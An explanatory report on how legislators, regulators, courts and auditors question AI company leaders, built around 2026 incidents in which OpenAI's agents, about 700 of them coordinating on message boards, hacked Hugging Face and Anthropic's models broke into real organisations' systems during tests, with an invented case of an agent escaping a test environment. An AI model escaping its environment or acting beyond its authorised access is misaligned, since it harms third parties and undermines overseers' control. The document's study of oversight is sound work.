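# Questioning the leaders of AI companies: how outside overseers get reliable answers

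## Who questions AI company leaders, and why their answers can mislead

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on questioning. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models. They test those models in-house, and outsiders learn what happened mostly by asking the companies' leaders. The questions may come in a televised hearing, a letter with a deadline, or a meeting between an auditor and a head of security. The person answering nearly always knows more than the person asking and usually has something to lose.

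An external overseer is a person or body outside the company that questions it or checks its work. Legislators and their committees want to know what went wrong and what the leaders knew at the time, partly to decide whether the law should change. Regulators and state attorneys general ask whether a company broke a rule or misled the public. Courts need to establish who knew of a danger, and when, because liability for a harm can depend on it. Government institutes with technical staff ask what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a power company's network, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. Auditors and third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or examine a company's safety practices, ask whether the company's claims match its records. The powers of these overseers differ greatly. A Senate committee can compel testimony, while an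 evaluator usually works by invitation.

Several of these overseers turned to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). About three weeks later, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). Auditors are in a weaker position. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed that September provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats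 set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### What the company holds

Much of this activity goes back to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI held nearly everything an outsider would need to reconstruct the episode: the logs of what the agents did, their instructions, the alerts from its own security systems, and any messages its staff exchanged about it. For an independent view, it let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises.

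Representative Greg Casar found this far too little. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Casar (2026) objected that the researchers did not have all the models' output, and that OpenAI had limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Altman. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) gave the period as one week. The two members of Congress therefore gave different figures for how much of the record the auditors had seen in the same audit.

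Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in their report. OpenAI's technical report describes a thorough investigation, with outside advisers engaged to validate the key findings. Both statements may well be true, but an overseer cannot learn from either what happened outside the auditors' window. Some of that came out by accident when independent researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. According to Blumenthal's summary, the researchers suggest that OpenAI had known about it by June.

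In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. Several US states have passed AI laws since then, but in October 2026 Fortune still summarized Nolan's article by saying that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

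Employees who go around their leaders take a risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns, but the three dispute its account. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise the matter inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Government overseers therefore have an advantage, because an employee may have legal protection when she talks to them but not when she tells an evaluator the same thing.

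Some of the secrecy has a legitimate reason. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, it withheld some kinds of information, such as the designs of its models, which it said carried a high risk of leaking. But here too, the company decided what to withhold.

### Seven ways an answer fails

A reliable answer is true, leaves out nothing material, and is specific enough for someone else to check. "We take security extremely seriously" may be true, but it is too vague for an overseer to check. If a leader instead says "It happened three times, on these dates, and the logs still exist," an auditor can start with the logs.

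Suppose a committee asks the head of an AI company whether any of its models reached the open internet without permission during testing this year. It has happened three times.

| Failure | What the leader does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | States something he knows to be false | "No, that has never happened." |
| Omission | Withholds a relevant fact or leaves a mistaken belief standing | A senator remarks that the tests evidently stayed offline, and the chief executive lets the remark pass. |
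| Paltering | Misleads with statements that are true | "We design every test environment to be sealed off from the internet." |
| Dodge | Answers a different question | "Our customers can switch off a model's internet access whenever they like." |
| Claimed ignorance | Professes not to know or remember something he does know | "I'm not aware of anything like that," says a chief executive who has read three reports on it. |
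| Honest error | Gives a wrong answer in good faith | "Once, in March," says a chief executive whose staff never told him about the other two. |
| Promise in place of a fact | Talks about the future when the question was about the past | "We will make certain that no model of ours ever does that." |

Misleading truths and omissions are probably a greater danger than outright lies. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 184 mid- and senior-level managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. While 21% admitted to lying in some or most of their negotiations, 52% admitted to paltering, which means misleading with true statements, and 57% to omission. Nearly a third considered their own paltering honest, compared with 5% for their lies.

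This survey covered negotiation rather than testimony, and one of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on where the paper's data came from, that she was involved in collecting the data for the managers' survey. One of them, Todd Rogers, has posted those data online. The same three say that she had no part in collecting data for the paper's experiments, which point the same way as the survey. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. In half the conditions they could either tell the truth or lie, and in the other half they could either tell the truth or palter. Of those who could palter, 71% did, compared with 55% of those who could lie, even though the lie carried an 80% chance of a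 sale and the palter only 60%.

Paltering also works against a direct question, while omission often does not. A leader can leave something out only until someone asks about it, so a well-aimed question removes many omissions, and experiments on wording support this. But a leader can still palter by answering the question with a statement that is true but misleading. To catch this, the listener has to compare the answer with the question and notice what was left unanswered.

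Listeners often fail to notice when a speaker dodges a question, at least when nobody has warned them. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton showed 333 people online a clip from a mock political debate. The speaker always gave the same answer, about health care, but some viewers heard him asked about health care and others heard him asked about illegal drugs. Afterwards, 85% of the first group could pick out the question from four options, compared with 45% of the second. Most people in the second group who got it wrong thought he had been asked about health care. Among viewers who saw the dodge, 69% of those told to watch for whether he answered the question remembered it correctly, compared with 39% of those given no such instruction.

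A leader's claim not to know something is harder to assess. The head of a large company does not know most of what goes on inside it, and "I don't know, but our head of security does" is a reliable answer if it is true. But overseers still lack an answer if the person named says the matter is not their responsibility. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, about the smuggling of its AI chips into China. According to AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*, lawmakers said that Huang had portrayed the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for compliance with export controls. Teter told them that he was not in charge of compliance.

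To an outsider, honest error and omission can look identical. Casar complains that the Hugging Face attack was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested, with roughly 1,200 agents coordinating on a message board and some 700 of them taking part in the attack. OpenAI may have held back what it knew in July, or it may not have known yet. OpenAI has the internal records that would help settle the question.

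Companies also commonly reply by pointing to something they have already published, which fits none of the rows neatly. OpenAI did this in its August response to Casar, and a spokesman did it again in September when the senators' letters arrived, as ABC News reports. That is a fine answer if the published document contains the facts. Casar lists nine matters on which he says the document OpenAI cited did not contain them. The first, which is close to the invented question above, is how many times OpenAI's models had obtained unauthorised access to the internet. He says OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but gave no number.

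### Four ways of asking

In an information-gathering interview, the interviewer builds rapport and asks open questions, such as "Take me through the week when you found out", to get a full account before challenging any of it. The approach suits an overseer who does not yet know what to ask about. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a regular programme that could use it, in which a US government agency would interview employees of the leading AI companies, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. The weakness of the approach is that a witness who means to mislead can speak at length without being challenged.

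In evidence-based questioning, the questioner uses documents or data they already hold to test the answer. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company, then asks for a list of every one. A reply of "none" would contradict that employee. Because Blumenthal was writing a letter, he more or less had to show his evidence at the outset. Psychologists have developed a technique called strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer gets an account first and reveals the evidence later, in planned steps.

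Promise-focused questioning asks for specific commitments, or asks whether the company kept earlier ones. Casar asked whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before such guardrails exist. He says he got no answer to either question. A promise is a poor answer to a question about the past, but an overseer who deliberately asks for one with a date and a measurable result can later check whether the company kept it. The first commitment Casar sought is arguably too broad to check this way, since he and OpenAI could disagree about what counts as a recurrence.

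Adversarial examination, as in cross-examination, challenges the witness with contradictions and with leading questions, which suggest their own answer. Examiners especially favour prior inconsistent statements, which are things the witness said or wrote earlier that conflict with the present answer. Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts told Huang, "You personally told members of this committee that chip smuggling was not an issue." Huang testified that he had learned in early 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was potentially diverting Nvidia's chips to China. For more than a year, according to Business Standard's *Five major takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate hearing*, he had said there was no evidence of diversion. The statements conflict, but a well-prepared witness can defend them by distinguishing suspicion from evidence.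 Huang told the senators that Nvidia had still found no proof against Megaspeed.

One session can include all four. A questioner might ask for an open account, produce a document that contradicts it, press the witness on the contradiction if the explanation is weak, and finish by getting a date for whatever the company commits to fixing. The order probably matters a lot, because a witness whom a senator calls a liar at the start is unlikely to volunteer much afterward.

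### Students, mock suspects and executives

Most experiments on questioning used people quite unlike a chief executive, such as students, online workers, and volunteers told to play suspects and lie. The face-to-face negotiation in *Artful Paltering* involved 80 students with, on average, under three years of work experience. The 184 managers only filled in a questionnaire. None of these people had rehearsed with lawyers or had to consider the effect of their answers on a share price.

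Researchers use laboratory experiments because they can then know who is lying. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem with relying on real cases. Police forces and secret services around the world use a method called Scientific Content Analysis to look for signs of lying in statements. Its supporters often cite a study of real criminal suspects that reported about 85% accuracy, but in most of those cases nobody knew who had lied. Laboratory tests in which the researchers did know have found no evidence that the method works. Experiments have limits too, because their participants are unlike the witnesses in real cases. They also hold constant things that vary from one real case to the next, such as the quality of the interview, and almost all of them come from rich Western countries.

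Applying these results to executives involves some guesswork. Legal preparation probably makes outright lies rarer and pushes witnesses towards omissions, statements that are true but misleading, and claims not to remember. It may also make the signs of lying that researchers have found less clear. In experiments that Vrij and colleagues describe, liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers even about the true parts of their stories, apparently to keep things simple. A chief executive whose lawyers have told him to keep his answers short will also give fewer details, whether or not he has anything to hide.

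## Choosing the forum and the powers behind it

Overseers can put the same question to a chief executive in a letter, at a televised hearing, or in a closed room with a stenographer. The forum determines whether the executive has to answer, how long the questioning lasts, and what he risks by lying. The table lists the six main forums used in the US. A subpoena is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents, and a deposition is sworn questioning outside a courtroom.

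| Forum | Who can compel an answer | Oath | Who asks, and for how long | Public | Penalty for a false or missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from members of Congress | Nobody | No | Members, in writing, with a deadline that has no legal force | Usually, because members tend to publish the exchange | None for silence. A false answer is probably a crime only if the letter belongs to a committee's inquiry |
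| Public hearing | A committee, by subpoena | If the committee wants one | Members, usually for five minutes each | Yes | Contempt for refusing, up to five years in prison for a knowing lie |
| Transcribed interview | Nobody, though a committee may threaten a subpoena | Usually not | Mostly staff lawyers, often for a whole day | No, but the committee may release the transcript | None for declining a question, up to five years for a knowing lie |
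| Committee deposition | A committee, by subpoena | Yes | Mostly staff lawyers, in the House in rounds of up to an hour for each party | No, but the committee may release the transcript | Contempt for refusing, up to five years for a knowing lie |
| Formal demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, which can ask a court to enforce it | Usually | Agency lawyers, in writing or in person, over weeks or months | No | Contempt of court for defying a judge's order, up to five years for a knowing lie |
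| Court testimony | Either side in the case, by subpoena | Yes | Lawyers for both sides, for up to seven hours in a federal civil deposition and often longer at trial | Trials yes, depositions usually not | Contempt or other sanctions for refusing, up to five years for a knowing lie |

Civil courts can make a company's claim of ignorance much harder to defend. Under the federal rules, a party can list topics and require the company to send someone who has prepared on everything the company can reasonably find out about them. But judges sometimes excuse a chief executive from a deposition if a less senior employee knows as much about the matter.

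### What US law punishes

Someone who ignores a congressional subpoena commits contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries one to twelve months in jail. Enforcement is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI. The committee votes, then the full House or Senate, and then federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, both former White House advisers, each served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Almost three years passed between Bannon's subpoena and his first day in prison.

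A witness can also refuse to answer if the truth might help convict him of a crime. Companies have no such right, so a committee can still demand the company's records when its chief executive stays silent.

Two criminal laws cover lies. Perjury is knowingly lying under oath about something material. The false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, also covers unsworn statements and punishes anyone who conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". An executive who lies in an unsworn interview with committee staff therefore faces roughly the same prison term as one who lies under oath. But section 1001 applies to a congressional inquiry only if it has the authority of a committee, a subcommittee or another congressional body, so it probably doesn't cover answers to a letter that some members send on their own initiative.

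Neither law does much about answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the film producer Samuel Bronston was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had once had a personal account too. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because it was the lawyer's job to notice that the answer did not fit the question and ask again. Since managers admit to misleading with true statements far more often than to lying, perjury law probably does not cover most of what an overseer should worry about.

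### Regulators and misleading answers

The FTC, which polices competition and unfair or deceptive business practices, has two main ways to get information. Under section 6(b) of its founding act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. When it does suspect a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, sworn written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance.

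These powers could make the FTC's 2026 investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic more demanding than anything Congress had done by that autumn. FTC lawyers can spend months on one company and demand more when an answer is vague. The public may see little of this, since FTC investigations are confidential and the answers usually come out only if the commission sues, settles or publishes a report. AI safety also fits awkwardly within the FTC's remit. A model's breaking out of a test is not in itself a deceptive business practice, although it may be evidence of one if the company had told customers that its tests were secure.

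State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which several of them sent on 4 August, argues that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law.

California also has a law written for AI developers, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. Statements that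 were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The law applies whether or not the speaker is under oath, and in any forum, so it could arguably cover an answer in a letter to a member of Congress that section 1001 does not reach. But $1 million is a small sum for these companies, and many of the answers an overseer wants, such as who knew what in June, may not count as statements about catastrophic risk.

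Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission is investigating a Europe-wide risk. For the evaluation, the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

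Article 101 allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, even if the company was only negligent. An answer like Bronston's, which was not a crime in the United States, could therefore lead to a large fine in the EU. But the company pays the fine, and the executive who gave the answer faces no prison term under the Act.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points to a possible gap. OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal and never on the market, and it is unsettled whether the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers such a model. The article adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has used its powers, because its AI Office publishes nothing about them.

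### Parliaments and executives who stay abroad

A British select committee can summon witnesses, put them under oath, and demand papers. The penalties for ignoring it have more or less fallen out of use. The House of Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880.

In 2018, the Commons committee investigating Facebook's use of personal data could enforce its demands for evidence only against people in Britain. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear, and the committee could do little more than promise a formal summons the next time he entered the country. Later that year, it learned that Ted Kramer, an American software executive who was suing Facebook, was visiting London with a set of the company's internal documents. Parliament's serjeant-at-arms went to Kramer's hotel, and the committee got the documents.

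Australia has clearer penalties. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can jail a person for up to six months, or fine a person up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000. But Australia has no practical way to enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. Sam Altman, for example, did not appear before an Australian inquiry. A parliament can instead summon the head of the local office, but that person may know almost nothing about how the company tests its models. The European approach of tying fines to worldwide turnover is probably stronger for a country where no leading AI company has its headquarters, because the fines do not depend on anyone travelling there.

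### Five minutes or twelve hours

If 20 committee members each have five minutes to question a panel of four company leaders, the hearing allows 100 minutes of questioning, or an average of 25 minutes per leader. A 12-hour interview with one of those leaders allows 720 minutes before breaks, nearly 29 times as much.

The 25 minutes are also split among the members. A member who divides her time equally has 75 seconds for each witness, including his answers and any speech of her own. A chief executive can use up most of that by praising his safety team. The next member then starts on another subject, such as export controls or children's use of chatbots, and the earlier question goes unanswered.

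Staff counsel, the lawyers who work for the committee, can do much better with an hour. They have usually read the documents and can notice when an answer doesn't quite fit the question. They can then ask it again more narrowly and return to it later. They also have less reason to perform, because voters aren't watching.

Staff of the Senate Watergate committee discovered President Nixon's secret recordings through a private interview. On 13 July 1973 they questioned Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide who had decided not to volunteer what he knew but to answer truthfully if anyone asked him directly. Several hours in, a staff lawyer named Donald Sanders asked, and Butterfield told them about the recordings. Three days later another committee lawyer, Fred Thompson, already knowing the answer, asked Butterfield about them in a televised hearing. Twenty senators with five minutes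 each would probably not have discovered the recordings without the staff interview.

Counsel lose most of their advantage if they have to question a witness in five-minute segments. At the 2018 hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, Republican senators gave their time to Rachel Mitchell, an experienced sex-crimes prosecutor, who questioned Christine Blasey Ford about her allegation of sexual assault. Mitchell had to stop every five minutes for a Democratic senator, and she remarked during the hearing that no study recommended interviewing someone this way. House committees can avoid the problem because House rules let them set aside up to an hour, divided equally between the parties, for staff to question a witness in public.

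Closed interviews also have drawbacks. The public sees nothing until the committee releases a transcript, and either party can leak the parts it likes. In a voluntary interview, the witness can also decline questions or leave. Committees often counter this by threatening a subpoena. Three Republican chairmen did so in November 2026 when they asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for an interview, according to IANS's *US: House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026).

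### Whether an oath makes people more honest

Even without the threat of prosecution, an oath might make people more honest by appealing to their conscience. *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a Montpellier laboratory with a two-player game. A computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the sender, who reported it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number, and both players' payments depended on whether it matched the die. Only the sender knew the amounts. In the "selfish" version, a successful lie raised the sender's payoff from 20 to 21 and cut the receiver's from 20 to 15. In other versions, a successful lie helped both players, helped only the receiver, or hurt both.

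Before they knew what the experiment was about, half the senders got a form headed "Solemn Oath", on which they could swear on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They were free to refuse, but 115 of 120 signed. The researchers also gave half the senders neutral instructions and the other half instructions that called a false message a lie. In the main experiment, 240 senders sent four messages each. A second experiment used only the selfish version and the version that benefited both players, and its 224 senders sent one message each.

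| Experiment and instructions | Lies without an oath | Lies with an oath |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Main experiment, false messages called lies | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| Second experiment, neutral | 43.9% | 27.3% |
| Second experiment, false messages called lies | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The oath clearly worked when the instructions called false messages lies. With those instructions, the oath raised the number of senders in the main experiment who never lied from 14 of 60 to 32 of 60, and cut selfish lies from 35% to 16.7%. With neutral instructions, the oath had no statistically significant effect in the main experiment but did in the second one. In the main experiment, liars given neutral instructions took a median of 37 seconds to decide if they had sworn the oath, and 31 seconds if they had not. Jacquemet and colleagues take this to mean that the oath made liars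 hesitate, but that they considered lying part of the game.

A later, much larger test found smaller effects. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played an online game about paying tax. Of the 21 oaths tested, 10 raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Little of this may carry over to a chief executive at a hearing. The players in Montpellier were mostly students, who earned about €12 for 50 minutes, and nobody faced prison or any other penalty for breaking the oath. The game also allowed only a true number or a false one, so it did not test whether people under oath switch to misleading truths. Still, an oath is easy for a committee to administer, and the results give a chair some reason to say, just before the important questions, that a deliberately misleading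 answer counts as a lie.

### The letters of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent three letters about the summer's security incidents. Two went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the other, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The Democrats were in the minority, and minority members cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains.

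The letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), has 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, the first of which has eight parts. The signatories ask when the agents first reached the internet, whether anyone had warned the company, and what OpenAI still does not know. They also ask OpenAI to release the logs, and set a deadline of 24 August. The letter from Casar's office to Anthropic (2026) concerns three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. It has 17 numbered questions and the same deadline.

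Both companies replied, Anthropic on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, on 31 August, by Casar's account. Neither released the logs. On 2 September Casar told both companies that their answers were insufficient and gave them until 15 September to complete them.

The letters did produce some facts. The Democrats had asked whether Anthropic learned of its incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. According to Casar (2026), Anthropic replied that it began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic gave this specific and rather embarrassing answer without being forced to.

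Other answers were much less detailed. The Democrats had asked whether Anthropic had any evidence, apart from the transcripts, that the models really believed they were in a simulation. Casar says that Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results. It also did not say how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar is a critic of both companies, so his letters focus on the gaps in their answers. But a company that can choose which of 17 or 23 questions to answer will probably skip the most damaging ones, and a letter from the minority gives it little reason to answer them.

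OpenAI does not appear to have published a second reply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again in late October. This time they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

Other letters to OpenAI looked similar but had more power behind them. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley's letter of 9 September, from a Republican-led Senate subcommittee, demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).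 Because his letter was part of a subcommittee investigation, a knowingly false answer to it would probably be a crime under section 1001, while the same answer to Casar probably would not.

The November elections changed Casar's position. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will take control of both chambers, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for answers to the questions they left unanswered in August, if its chair agrees.

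## Building the record before the interview

The committees that gain subpoena power in January 2027 would probably learn more if they read the logs and talked to the engineers before questioning the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, instead of calling them in the first week.

### From a list of facts to a list of witnesses

Preparation starts with a list of the facts the overseer has to establish. With a specific question such as "On what date did a senior manager first learn that the agent had left its test environment?", staff know which records to ask for and when they can stop looking. "What went wrong?" is too broad to guide their reading. Two overseers looking into the same incident may draw up quite different lists, because a legislator who wants to change the law needs different facts from a regulator who suspects that a company deceived its customers.

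Many companies automatically delete chat messages and logs after a set period, so on the first day the overseer should ask the company to preserve its records, even before anyone knows exactly which ones matter. After an AI incident, these would include the raw logs of what the model did, the instructions it was given, the settings of the test environment, automatic security alerts, staff messages and reports to the board. The overseer should request the originals as well as any summary, and should ask for records from several months before the first known event. A period as short as the one OpenAI allowed its outside researchers may miss the early warnings.

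Staff can build a timeline from these records. It needs to include the date of each event and the date each relevant person found out about it. If outsiders know only when an incident happened and when it was announced, they cannot tell whether the company took a long time to notice the incident, as Anthropic says it did, or delayed announcing it.

Investigators next interview engineers, security staff and former employees, before any leader. *Framing Questions*, a guide for congressional staff from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), advises them not to ask a question at a hearing unless they already know the answer. Early interviews are one way to learn those answers. The guide also suggests bringing in people from other disciplines, who may notice things in the documents that the staff would miss. But the company's lawyers will probably ask each employee what the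 investigators wanted to know, so the chief executive will arrive better prepared.

Finally, staff identify the questions that only a particular witness can answer. They can get the time of an alert from an engineer or a log, but only the chief executive can explain why he rejected a request to stop testing, so his few minutes at a hearing are better spent on that question.

### A page from a claims table

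A claims table lists each public statement the company has made, with the evidence for and against it. The page below concerns an invented company, Calder AI. In March, an agent that Calder was testing broke out of its test environment and copied files from a hospital supplier's server. Calder announced this on 14 April.

| Public claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
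| "We learned of this on 9 April." (Chief executive, 14 April) | Calder opened its formal incident report on 9 April. | The security team received an automatic alert on 22 March, and an engineer replied to it the next day. | The engineer, about whom she told. Then the chief executive, about when he first heard. |
| "This was an isolated event." (Blog post, 14 April) | The March logs show one break-in. | Calder has supplied no logs for other months. A former employee describes a similar event in January. | The head of infrastructure, who controls the logs. |
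| "No patient data was involved." (Chief executive, 16 April) | The supplier checked the copied files and found only invoices and stock lists. | None so far. | The supplier's head of security, to confirm. |
| "Our safety team can stop any test." (Chief executive, 20 April) | Company policy gives the head of safety a veto. | According to minutes of 25 March, she asked for a pause and the chief executive refused. | The head of safety, about why she asked. Then the chief executive, about why he refused. |
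| "Outside experts confirmed our findings." (Letter to a senator, 2 May) | A security firm signed a two-page letter. | The firm's contract covered only events after 9 April. | The firm's lead investigator. |

The minutes don't give the head of safety's reason for wanting a pause, so they don't establish that the chief executive knew about the break-in when he refused it on 25 March. She may have been worried about something else. Staff therefore need her answer before they question him. They can decide separately when to show him the minutes.

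Investigators can easily neglect the column of supporting evidence. POGO also tells staff that they are "trying to tell a story" and that a hearing should be practically scripted in advance. This is reasonable advice for holding an audience's attention, but investigators who have settled on a story may stop looking for evidence against it. In the invented case, the claim about patient data seems to be true, and a senator who attacked it would waste time and look careless.

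### Regular interviews with employees

An overseer who starts interviewing only after an incident may be too late to prevent harm. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose routine interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five AI developers. They suggest the US AI Safety Institute or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could run them. Interviewers would ask about the models' most impressive abilities, how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which abilities seem most worrying for national security, and the company's safety plans and culture.

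They argue that researchers are often the first to notice a new ability or a warning sign. When they wrote in 2024, an executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of safety tests, but a company whose researchers noticed something alarming outside a formal test had no duty to report it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which widened the gap.

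Interviewers also need to know what to do with a worrying answer. Wasil and colleagues describe a government staffer who hears about a dangerous model but does not know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters. They recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, with legal protection or rewards for those who come forward.

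Protecting the people interviewed is difficult because the teams are small. If only four people know about a failed test, asking management about it can identify the source. Routinely interviewing everyone on the team helps somewhat, because the company then learns little from who attended. The agency could also pool the answers before it raises anything with management. It should keep the company's lawyers out of the interviews, because they represent the company rather than the employee.

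No government appears to have set up such a programme. The US AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a different emphasis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come somewhat closer. It funded Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and its own *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) drew on expert interviews. Both projects asked experts what they thought AI would be able to do, which is much less sensitive than asking what recently went wrong at their employer.

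A larger academic project suggests that relying on volunteers would be hard. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only 25 agreed, including seven current and four former employees of the leading companies. The interviewers replaced names with pseudonyms, described employers only in general terms, and let people skip questions and review their quotations before publication. A government programme would probably need the companies' agreement, or a legal power, to hear from more than the few who volunteer.

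The same interviews give a reason to try. Field and colleagues report that 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. If those who expect in-house use are right, employees will know about the most capable models long before any customer or outside tester does.

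### Whistleblowers and the law

Some employees will contact an overseer without an invitation. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

Legal protection for these employees is patchy. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the US has no single whistleblower law. The main federal statute covers government employees, while the protections for private employees apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, though New York's also covers certain dangers to the public. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it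 is unclear whether current law would protect a hypothetical OpenAI employee who warned a government body that a model might break out of its test environment.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. These employees must also be reporting either a danger that meets the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. An engineer on a product team who reports a smaller danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct.

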